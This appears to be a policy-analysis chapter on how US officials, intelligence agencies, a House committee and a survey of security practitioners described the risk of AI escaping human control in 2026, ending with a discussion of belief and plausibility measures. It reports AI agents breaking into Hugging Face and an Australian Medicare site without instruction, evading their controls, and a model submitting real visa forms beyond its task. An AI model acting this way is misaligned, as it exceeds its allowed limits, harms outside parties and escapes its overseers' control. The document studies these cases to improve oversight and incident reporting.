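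Trump's first statement is a forecast, and the July attack neither proves nor disproves it. Breaking into a company to pass a test falls far short of taking over the world, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, and by September Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators had all published evidence of a real attack. A listener who hears "the whole thing" could easily dismiss the incident along with the forecast, while another might wrongly treat the incident as proof of the forecast. A briefing can avoid both mistakes by describing the incident and the forecast in separate sentences and giving a likelihood only for the forecast.

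Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a narrower complaint in early October. According to the Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, he called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and wanted the laboratories to accept responsibility. An official can hold that view without doubting that the July attack happened.

### The Australian Medicare portal

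In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website without permission. The site held statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The agent had opened some non-public files, but the government's investigation found that it had not compromised patients' personal data.

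Australia therefore went about three months without knowing it had a breach to investigate. On 28 July OpenAI had written that, "Based on our review to date", it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well have been true, and in terms of damage it still is, but it would have given an Australian official no reason to check the Medicare site.

A company can be late in telling a government about an incident because it has not noticed it or because it has chosen to keep quiet. The government's 18 recommendations of 10 November included mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, which addresses only the second problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it connected them to the attack, so a law requiring it to report attacks on other companies as soon as it knew of them would not have produced an earlier warning. For that, the law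 would have to cover agents that evade their controls inside the company, as OpenAI's staff had seen them do on 27 June.

### The task force

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's office publishes the Annual Threat Assessment and sets the American rules on likelihood and confidence. The group's name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", and he has told government departments to use the new term. This makes threat inflation harder to avoid, because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by contrast, describes the model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to one already on sale.

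The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Ekonomist, a Turkish magazine citing Reuters, says the period began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report would be due around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the work could continue longer and that officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing the risks. The charter also calls for a review of how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government. According to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*, the group used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a study of the risks and did not discuss new laws.

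By then, a new case had made reporting more urgent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real one on a State Department website. Between May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

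Companies then heard three versions of their duty in little more than a week. The task force said that they must disclose incidents immediately, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 16 October three government bodies published guidance that included notifying the government as a voluntary step. The next day Clayton said in a television interview that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He added, of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". By that standard, a company must repair the damage regardless of why its product misbehaved.

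*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, takes the same approach. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent took significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromised the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The definition does not mention motive or damage to outsiders, so OpenAI could have reported its agents' behaviour on 27 June without knowing what they wanted or what they would do next. However, "significant" is open to interpretation, and OpenAI's on-call staff had not thought the behaviour serious enough to stop the test.

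In November the task force discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and how to protect them from legal trouble if they did. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report incidents. IBTimes UK's headline described the task force as "confronting" rogue agents, but its article describes a discussion of reporting procedures. The administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December.

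The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main concern as misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors looking for a culprit are poorly suited to a case like the July attack, in which nobody had misused OpenAI's agents.

By December the government was still relying mainly on promises from AI companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that, after talks with officials, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee their safety teams was to meet by 31 January 2027.

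Official wording had improved in at least one case. On 2 December American cyber agencies published a statement about weaknesses that AI models had found in encryption. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies judged that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" but that fast progress was a reason to upgrade systems sooner. The statement separates developers' findings from the agencies' conclusions, and gives a reason to act despite the mild conclusion. It is less clear about the danger itself, since a threat could be immediate for a few systems without being widespread.

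### The proposed investigations board

The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of the bills House Republicans introduced in November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The bill's sponsor, Morgan Luttrell, had questioned Anthropic's witness in 2025. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would look for the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody could face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.

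That protection should make companies more willing to talk, but METR's experience shows why a board would need more. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

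If Congress let a permanent public board demand a company's logs and choose its own questions, the board would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back. It could also examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour and whether other companies' models shared it. Without those powers, it would depend on the company's cooperation, as METR did.

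## What US intelligence and its House overseers wrote about AI in 2026

Officials could get a view of AI from US intelligence agencies instead of AI companies. In March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which comprises 18 agencies, wrote in its Annual Threat Assessment that people must keep control of AI, but it did not say how likely they are to lose it. Five months later, the House committee that oversees the agencies warned about AI disasters that nobody expects, also without saying how likely they are. The committee wrote almost entirely about people misusing AI, although OpenAI had admitted six weeks earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a target no person had chosen.

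### A page about AI

The assessment devotes about a page to AI and also covers drug cartels, missiles, terrorism and much else. Only two sentences on that page deal with controlling AI. Most of the page is about competition with China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and about the advanced chips that large models need.

In the first, the agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The second follows a list of uses for AI, including choosing targets, designing weapons, attacking and defending networks, and steering uncrewed vehicles. The agencies wrote that such uses carry risks and that careful engineering must mitigate the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys AI widely for these purposes.

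Both sentences are advice. The agencies did not say how likely a loss of control is, when it might happen or how good the evidence is, which readers of a threat assessment need to know. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and another who thinks it is one in three could both conclude that the agencies agreed with them.

"AI autonomy" is vague too, since it could mean an agent that evades its operators or just a drone whose software picks the wrong target. American forces and agencies would want most of the listed uses for themselves, so the warning seems mainly about the government's own systems. The agencies wanted the engineering to come first, though they had written a few lines earlier that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts.

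### What the agencies wrote about missiles and hackers

On other subjects, the agencies often used the standard American words for likelihood or gave a date.

| Subject | What the agencies wrote | Likelihood | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | It is essential to keep it | None | None |
| "AI autonomy" | Engineering must reduce the risk before wide deployment | None | None |
| Quantum computing | No country has built a machine that can break today's encryption | None | "Unclear" |
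| Hostile states' hackers and ransomware groups | They will continue their attacks | "Almost certainly" | None |
| Hacking by Iran's supporters abroad | It will be less technically advanced | "Probably" | None |
| Chinese, Russian and North Korean missiles and anti-satellite weapons | The three countries will keep improving them | "Almost certainly" | Next five years |
| Missiles that threaten the United States | The number will rise from over 3,000 to over 16,000 | None (a projection) | By 2035 |

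None of these passages gives a confidence level, so AI was not unusual in lacking one. The lack of any stated likelihood is more revealing, though it extends to the whole technology chapter. That chapter never uses "probably" or "likely" and is closer to an introduction to the subject than an assessment of it. On quantum computing, however, the agencies acknowledged that the time frame was unclear and listed the reasons, such as the difficulty of building larger machines. They could have written something similar about losing control of AI.

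The agencies used some of their firmest language for easy predictions. In the passage on hacking, they predicted that people who profit from hacking will "almost certainly" continue, a term that means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent on the American scale.

That passage does not mention AI. By then Anthropic had told Congress that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for espionage. One sentence from the agencies on whether they agreed would have given officials a public second opinion on the company's account.

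The agencies wrote that "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine had forced both sides to devise new countermeasures within weeks. As in the UN experts' paragraph on Libya, the "or" means readers can't tell whether any of the weapons chose their own targets.

### Why there was no estimate

The agencies used information available up to 14 March 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 24 days later, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it would be unfair to blame the agencies for missing either event. However, they also gave no estimate based on what they already knew, and the cutoff date does not explain that omission.

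The document's focus on threats "primarily during the next year" is a weak explanation for leaving the subject out. The agencies projected missile numbers nine years ahead, and their introduction allows for dangers where early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future". They also brought up human control of AI. If they thought a loss of control was too remote to worry about for a year, they could usefully have called it "very unlikely" in that period.

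The agencies may instead have reached a judgement and classified it. Their foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", but that offer covers every topic in the document, including drug cartels. Agencies classify judgements largely to protect their sources, and much of the evidence about AI agents comes from tests and incidents that companies have published themselves. The agencies also stated publicly that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, a judgement that probably rests on far more sensitive sources. Still, the public record cannot rule out a classified estimate.

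The remaining explanation is that the agencies had not reached a judgement. It needs the fewest assumptions, because in mid-March the public evidence consisted mostly of laboratory tests, theory and one company's description of the Chinese campaign. But no published statement confirms it. The public record counts against the first explanation but can't be used to choose between the other two, because an agency would have published nothing whether it had no judgement or a secret one.

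The agencies could have cleared this up by adding a sentence such as "We have not reached a judgement on how likely this is." That would also have been closer to ICD 203, the American rules on expressing uncertainty.

### Three readings of the assessment

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the American journalist Klippenstein (2026) praised the agencies for their restraint, writing that they "echo none of the hysterics dominating the news". He thinks nearly everyone in the argument about AI has something to sell, including the companies that warn of catastrophe and the rivals who mock them. He quoted the two sentences about control and one about AI's "significant impact on national security", and called them the "sum total" of the agencies' views on the dangers of AI. He concluded that the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there".

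Klippenstein is right to be suspicious of people with products to sell, but his conclusion does not follow from the quotations. Two of the three are about people keeping control of software, which is not really a larger version of an old threat. The agencies also wrote, at the start of the same chapter, that AI and quantum computing "open up new risks". He treated the lack of an estimate as a low estimate. He wrote on 14 September, six months after the agencies' cut-off date and two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

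Klippenstein's other sources support him better. He cites a Department of Homeland Security list of five AI dangers, most of which existed in some form before AI, and research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, on the physical and practical obstacles to AI causing human extinction. But an official may also have to deal with losses of control that kill nobody, such as when OpenAI's agents caused trouble for Hugging Face.

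Montgomery and Yang (2026) complained in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the assessment "hedges on the most pressing threats". They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that generally favours a hard line against China and Iran. The threats they meant were current hacking operations by hostile states, a crisis over Taiwan and the situation in Europe, so citing them as critics of the AI page misreads them. They approved of the technology chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". This is close to Klippenstein's reading, though he found it reassuring and they did not.

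Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, defended the agencies in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He replied only to the criticisms about hacking. He argued that a public assessment exists to show which threats the government puts first, and that companies that need the names and methods of particular hacking groups can get them through classified channels. He thought the document should aim to be reliable rather than alarming, and that its writers should resist "trying to fill knowledge gaps with speculation".

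That is a good reason not to invent a probability for a loss of control, but writers should still tell readers whether there is a gap, which they can do without speculating. Iasiello also praised the agencies for describing technological competition "without prescribing policy responses". This is mostly true, but the two sentences about control are almost entirely prescriptive.

### The House committee and the "failure of imagination"

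The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them in part on a "failure of imagination", because the government had not taken seriously a threat unlike those it knew. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) applies that phrase to AI. Members of both parties worked on the review for a year, and the committee approved its release by voice vote on 31 August at a memorial to one of the hijacked flights. The committee's accompanying press release, *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026), lists three main observations, none of them about AI, and 20 recommendations, including one about AI.

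The comparison with 2001 came from a witness, Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. He told the committee that AI was "advancing faster than our institutions are adapting" and that private companies held the most important data. The committee presented this as evidence that policymakers lacked urgency. Buchanan had described threats that do not fit existing categories, but the committee next gave familiar examples, writing that AI helps America's adversaries hack, produce propaganda and gather information. It cited no incident or test for any of these.

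The eleventh recommendation is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning rare and severe events that almost nobody foresees. The committee's example was a terrorist who uses a language model to help build a biological weapon, but researchers, companies and Gladstone had been warning about that for years. The events of July would have been a better example, since even OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents.

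The recommendation cites no source. Its central claim is that advanced models "have the possibility of making it significantly easier" for terrorists and others to carry out more destructive attacks. That wording could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one. The committee concluded that the agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to prevent such misuse. This is not a specific measure, as Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* complained.

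Gizmodo also recalled that much of the failure in 2001 had little to do with imagination, because American agencies had tracked two of the future hijackers, lost them, and missed four chances that year to resume the search. OpenAI did not need imagination either, because its own records contained a warning two weeks before the July attack.

Buchanan's point about private companies is therefore more useful than the slogan. In a separate recommendation, the House Intelligence Committee asked the agencies to exchange more threat information with private firms, but it did not ask AI companies to report when their own systems evade controls.

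Analysts can also imagine threats that aren't real. Thirteen months after the 2001 attacks, American analysts described Iraqi weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to imagine threats routinely, but also to analyze them rigorously and list warning signs. The House committee repeated this advice in a passage about analysts' skills. It named no warning signs for AI, although agents setting up their own message board would have been an obvious one.

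### Misuse and autonomous action

The House committee discussed misuse of AI by people but not autonomous action by software. In its passages on AI and cyberattacks, the attackers are states, criminals and terrorists. It used the word "autonomous" for drones, and it came closest to discussing control when it asked for "human oversight" of the intelligence agencies' own AI tools. None of these passages mentions Hugging Face. METR's and OpenAI's full reports appeared five days before the review, probably too late to include, but OpenAI had admitted its role on 21 July.

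The omission matters because the two dangers need different precautions. A company can hinder a terrorist by training its model to refuse dangerous questions and by checking who its customers are. Those precautions would not have stopped the July attack, because the company was running the agents itself and did not want to harm Hugging Face, but better containment and monitoring might have.

People who heard about the review also took it as a warning about misuse. IANS headlined its report *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats*. In CBN News' *25 Years After 9/11, New 'Black Swan' Threats Test America's Defenses*, a former Homeland Security official said AI lets terrorists collect information about targets and build lethal devices more quickly. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the next strategic attack might involve AI, biological threats, economic pressure or "capabilities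 we have not yet fully contemplated". A forecast this broad is nearly impossible to prove wrong, so it gives officials little help in deciding what to prepare for.

The House review and the March assessment therefore hardly overlap, though both concern the risks of AI. The agencies warned about autonomy, probably in the government's own systems, and wanted engineers to deal with it before wide deployment. The committee warned about other people's use of AI, and wanted the agencies to "accelerate" their own "responsible adoption" of it. A department can adopt AI quickly and still deal with autonomy first if it tests its systems quickly and well. But officials could quote the committee to justify hurrying or the agencies to justify waiting, without learning from either how likely a loss of control is.

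### Fewer joint assessments

US intelligence agencies may now find it harder to produce an agreed estimate of that likelihood. In May the terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman told the House committee that the security system built after 2001 was "fraying, being dismantled, or falling into disrepair", according to IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is ‘fraying’*. The review records that in August 2025 ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies, announced changes to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments. ODNI also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which had studied long-range trends.

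*'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, adds that the CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the council in 2025, during a dispute with Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA had been the council's main author, and two people familiar with the matter said the council had slowed production since. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after American military action in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

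The agencies dispute part of this account. The CIA told Reuters that it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said that the number of assessments was close to its historical trend. Both statements could be true even if the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments, because an agency can comment on a draft without writing it, and the number of assessments does not show who wrote them. Most of the critics were anonymous, and some had left government and may have known little about recent work.

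Joint assessments are valuable partly because they show where agencies disagree. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was badly wrong, but its classified text at least recorded the dissents of the Air Force and the State Department. If the CIA writes alone, a reader may never learn that another agency disagrees. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that with separate sources of advice, "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

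Officials could have a wide choice of views on AI. An agency that breaks into foreign networks, one that protects American networks and one that studies weapons might each judge the same AI agent differently. A joint assessment would have to show an official where the agencies agreed and disagreed.

There is no public evidence that the dispute affected the AI page of the March assessment. The council prepared the assessment, and according to the foreword, every agency took part. Reuters also reported that some analysts avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation, but its sources did not say on which subjects. In September, President Trump called AI fears a hoax, which might make an analyst cautious about the topic but came too late to influence the March assessment.

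Jay Clayton, who replaced Gabbard in August and now also leads the president's AI task force, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats. One official told Reuters that Clayton recognises the council's value. The CIA had not returned to writing assessments with the council when The Straits Times published the account.

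## Asking experts for a probability, and an alternative

Two days after the House committee approved its review, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, published a probability estimate, which the committee and the intelligence agencies had left out. It had asked 111 American security practitioners how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, and their median answer was 33 per cent. The figure is good evidence of what they thought in mid-2026 but a poor guide to what will happen. In May, a Georgetown University researcher had suggested that officials who ask for such a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

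### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology began the project in October 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that had promoted Gladstone's findings. According to the *AI Risk Barometer* page, the project was looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI. The term refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

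Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI and the Future of National Security* and took sole responsibility for the analysis. Two of the four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. But the funder published a statement in the month the project began, calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that one of the funder's staff recommended policies to the audience at the launch event.

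The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people finished, 16 of them in interviews. They included retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87 per cent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. But they were closer to a group of AI policy specialists than to the "cross-section" of the security establishment that the report describes. More than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs.

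Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who already thought AI important. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired general, nevertheless presents the sample size as a protection against bias. A larger sample reduces chance error, but not bias from who agrees to take part. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. If the other 239 people invited had all given lower figures, the share would have been 28 per cent instead of 87. If they had all given 10 per cent or more, it would have been 96 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the share among everyone invited cannot be determined from the survey.

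### What "outside human control" meant

The survey defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths caused by AI before 2050, and an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain. The report's methods chapter and its findings on loss of control neither define "outside human control" nor give the question in full.

One respondent may have imagined a system that nobody could switch off, and another an agent that briefly ignores its instructions. A third may have pictured people gradually handing their decisions to machines, which 39 per cent ranked among the top three threats. The event has already happened on the loosest of these readings, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but not on the strictest, because OpenAI could still shut them down. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced the attack,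 so respondents almost certainly answered without knowing about it.

Other answers suggest that many respondents had something fairly mild in mind. Although 87 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only 26 per cent thought a catastrophe by 2050 was that likely. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next 50 years below 1 per cent. An official who takes "one in three" to refer to human extinction has therefore misunderstood what most respondents meant.

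### The headline

Respondents also disagreed deeply, which the median does not show. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, so few respondents seem to have held the view that the median describes. In American estimative language, 15 per cent is "very unlikely", 33 is "unlikely" and 75 is "likely".

DiMolfetta (2026) reported the survey for the news site Nextgov in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*. His headline, about people losing control of AI, is accurate, though "dozens" understates a count that may have reached 97. But "at least 10%" groups somebody who answered 10% with somebody who answered 95%, and the headline leaves out the ten-year limit. An editor could have written, just as truthfully, that half of the experts thought a loss of control unlikely or very unlikely.

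Other accounts gave different impressions of the same survey. Cybersecurity Dive led with slow responses and weak legal frameworks, which respondents had named as the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. The Institute for Security and Technology titled its press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, echoing one respondent's written complaint. When asked how to balance speed and safety, 38 per cent of respondents chose "balanced", 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed.

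The largest distortion came from Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the survey. Mauro records her telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but only about a quarter of them had put the chance at 75 per cent or more. An official who heard her but did not read the report would have come away with roughly the opposite of the median answer.

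### Risk and acceptable risk

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent of respondents would accept less than 1 per cent, 12 per cent would accept 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit. The researchers compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk.

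Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher band than their limit, 9 put the two in the same band, and 22 put the risk in a lower band. The report's "striking" finding that 61 per cent judged the risk at or above the level they could accept combines the first two groups.

In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues correctly describe the result as applying to "those who answered both questions". The foreword instead refers to "a majority of respondents", though the 34 people in question were only 31 per cent of the 111 respondents. Elsewhere, the report claims that "most" experts think the risk exceeds their limit, but the result also included those who put the risk exactly at their limit. Only 45 per cent of the 56 who answered both questions put it above. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili spoke of the risk of people losing control and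 causing a catastrophe, but the question had covered catastrophes caused by AI in any way, including a terrorist's use of a model.

People are hard to classify when their estimate of the risk and the limit they would accept fall in the same band. Somebody who puts the risk at 1.5 per cent and would accept 4 per cent is comfortable with it, but both figures fall in the band from 1 to 5 per cent. When the two figures fall in different bands, many of the differences may be small, since an estimate just above 1 per cent and a limit just below it count as a clash.

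Still, the comparison is more useful to a policymaker than either figure alone. It shows that at least 25 people with experience of security policy think the country is taking a risk they would not accept. They may have misjudged the risk, but they have stated a preference that a minister can weigh against other people's.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The foreword warns AI companies that experts cannot agree "whether a loss of control would even be visible before it mattered". But the figures behind this claim come from a question about whether there would be reliable warning signs before an AGI-like system arrived. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents were confident that there would be, and 39 per cent were sceptical. A laboratory could see such a system coming for years and still lose control of it without warning, or it could fail to foresee the system but see signs that it was about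 to lose control.

One question in the cybersecurity section, which only people with relevant expertise answered, asked whether operators could detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent said this depended entirely on how the operators had set up the system, and 26 per cent thought it was difficult or impossible. The July attack supports the larger group's view, because OpenAI's staff had noticed what the agents were doing but let the test continue.

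Several respondents anticipated this problem in their written comments. One expected that "there will be signals" but doubted that people would be prepared for what followed. Others pointed out that the government had no threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. That complaint does not depend on a forecast, and an official can check it by asking who would receive such a warning and what that person could order.

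### What the median can support

Nobody can yet score these answers for accuracy. The nearest evidence is Friedman's survey, in which officials were far too confident. The institute's respondents knew their subject better than Friedman's officials knew theirs, but they were predicting something with no track record. Some also struggled with the format. When the researchers asked for an early, a middle and a late date for AGI-like systems and their successors, 19 of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order, such as a late date before the middle one.

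Averaging many answers cancels errors only if people make different errors. These respondents came from overlapping networks, and some had recommended each other. They also began answering three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Several commented that the government could not test advanced models for itself and had to take companies' claims on trust, so many estimates probably rested on the same few company reports. If the errors in 111 estimates had an average correlation of 0.1, the average of all 111 would be only as reliable as the average of about nine independent estimates.

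The institute's survey was still clearly better than the 4 to 20 per cent that Gladstone collected from a handful of laboratory researchers, because it published the number of respondents, the spread of their answers and how they were recruited. A survey by MIT researchers dealt with some of the remaining problems. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

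Seeing others' reasons lets people correct mistakes, but it also makes their final answers less independent. A stated definition may still be a poor one. The MIT researchers counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Their figures cannot be compared with the institute's.

A minister can use the institute's figure to judge what advice to expect. Advisers drawn from this group will mostly treat a loss of control as a real possibility, but they will disagree sharply about how likely it is. The survey is an even better guide to what they want done. Ninety-six per cent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and about three-quarters thought testing would be effective against catastrophic risks. The foreword goes too far in calling the results a verdict that the community has "largely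 gotten right", because nobody can know yet whether a forecast for 2036 is right.

### Belief and plausibility

Asked on the BBC in September about a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. The two remarks are compatible, but most people who hear about the interview will remember only the number.

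In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a probability is a poor answer to this kind of question. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Lohn separates randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance, because nobody has a record of past cases to count.

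His main example is a six-sided die, and you have seen three of its faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Judging by the faces you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six faces, and against it on only two. Somebody who reports "one in three" leaves out that half the die is unknown.

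Lohn therefore divides a total weight of 1 into three parts. One part is support for the outcome, another is support against it, and the rest is uncommitted because the evidence does not point either way. He then uses two measures from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory:

belief = support for the outcome

plausibility = 1 − support against the outcome

For the star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is the uncommitted weight. If you turned over the hidden faces, the gap would close and both measures would equal the ordinary probability. "Belief" here means the strength of the evidence, which can be much lower than a person's private confidence.

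The two measures can show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. He shows that both groups could have a belief of 0.0005. The sceptics might see much more evidence against a catastrophe, which would give them a plausibility of about 0.5, while the worried group's would be almost 1. More argument about the signs of danger would not resolve such a disagreement, but evidence about the safeguards might. Nobody asked the groups, so this is only a possibility. The same is true of the institute's respondents who answered 75 per cent. Some may have had strong evidence in mind, and others may have meant that they could not rule it out.

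### What a commander would learn

In a hypothetical case, a commander asks whether the AI agent that orders supplies for a military base will, at some point this year, keep placing orders after somebody tells it to stop. One adviser answers "50 per cent". A second adviser has found that a similar agent ignored a stop command in an ally's trial, and gives this evidence a weight of 0.2. The base's own agent obeyed in a short office test, and the adviser gives that a weight of 0.1. Nobody has tested the agent on the base's network, so the adviser leaves the remaining 0.7 uncommitted. The belief that the agent will keep ordering is therefore 0.2, and the plausibility, which adds the uncommitted weight, is 0.9.

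The table compares this answer with two different states of knowledge that both lead to "50 per cent". The last column uses Lohn's conversion, which divides support for the outcome by the total support for and against it.

| What the adviser knows | For | Against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long record in which such agents disobeyed half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
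| Almost nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Two small trials | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 67% |

An adviser who reports only "50 per cent" leaves out how much evidence supports the estimate, which the commander needs to know when deciding whether to test further. If the adviser has a long record, the commander will learn little from another test, and the base should prepare for an agent that disobeys about half the time. If the adviser knows almost nothing, or has only the two small trials, a week of testing on the base's network may be the best use of the commander's time.

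The 67 per cent in the last row depends on the convention used to calculate it. If the adviser instead split the uncommitted 0.7 evenly between the two outcomes, the same evidence would give a probability of 55 per cent. Lohn's formula also fails when all the evidence is on one side, because a weight of 0.01 for an outcome and nothing against it would give that outcome a probability of 100 per cent.

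The gap between belief and plausibility serves a similar purpose to a confidence level. An analyst who followed the American rules could write, "There is a roughly even chance that the agent will ignore a stop command. We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has tested it on our network." The commander would learn nearly as much from that as from Lohn's method, which also shows how much evidence there is on each side.

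### Objections to using two numbers

Readers who misunderstand "remote chance" may misunderstand "plausibility 0.9" even more. In ordinary English, "plausible" means believable, so many would think the agent will probably disobey. A journalist choosing between 0.2 and 0.9 would be tempted to report the larger number. Plausibility is also highest when nobody has looked for evidence against a claim, so a careless analyst could make any threat look serious by doing no research. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate stronger action. That should worry anyone concerned about threat inflation. Giving the figures for the opposite outcome as well would partly address the problem. In the commander's case, the claim that the agent will always obey has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.8.

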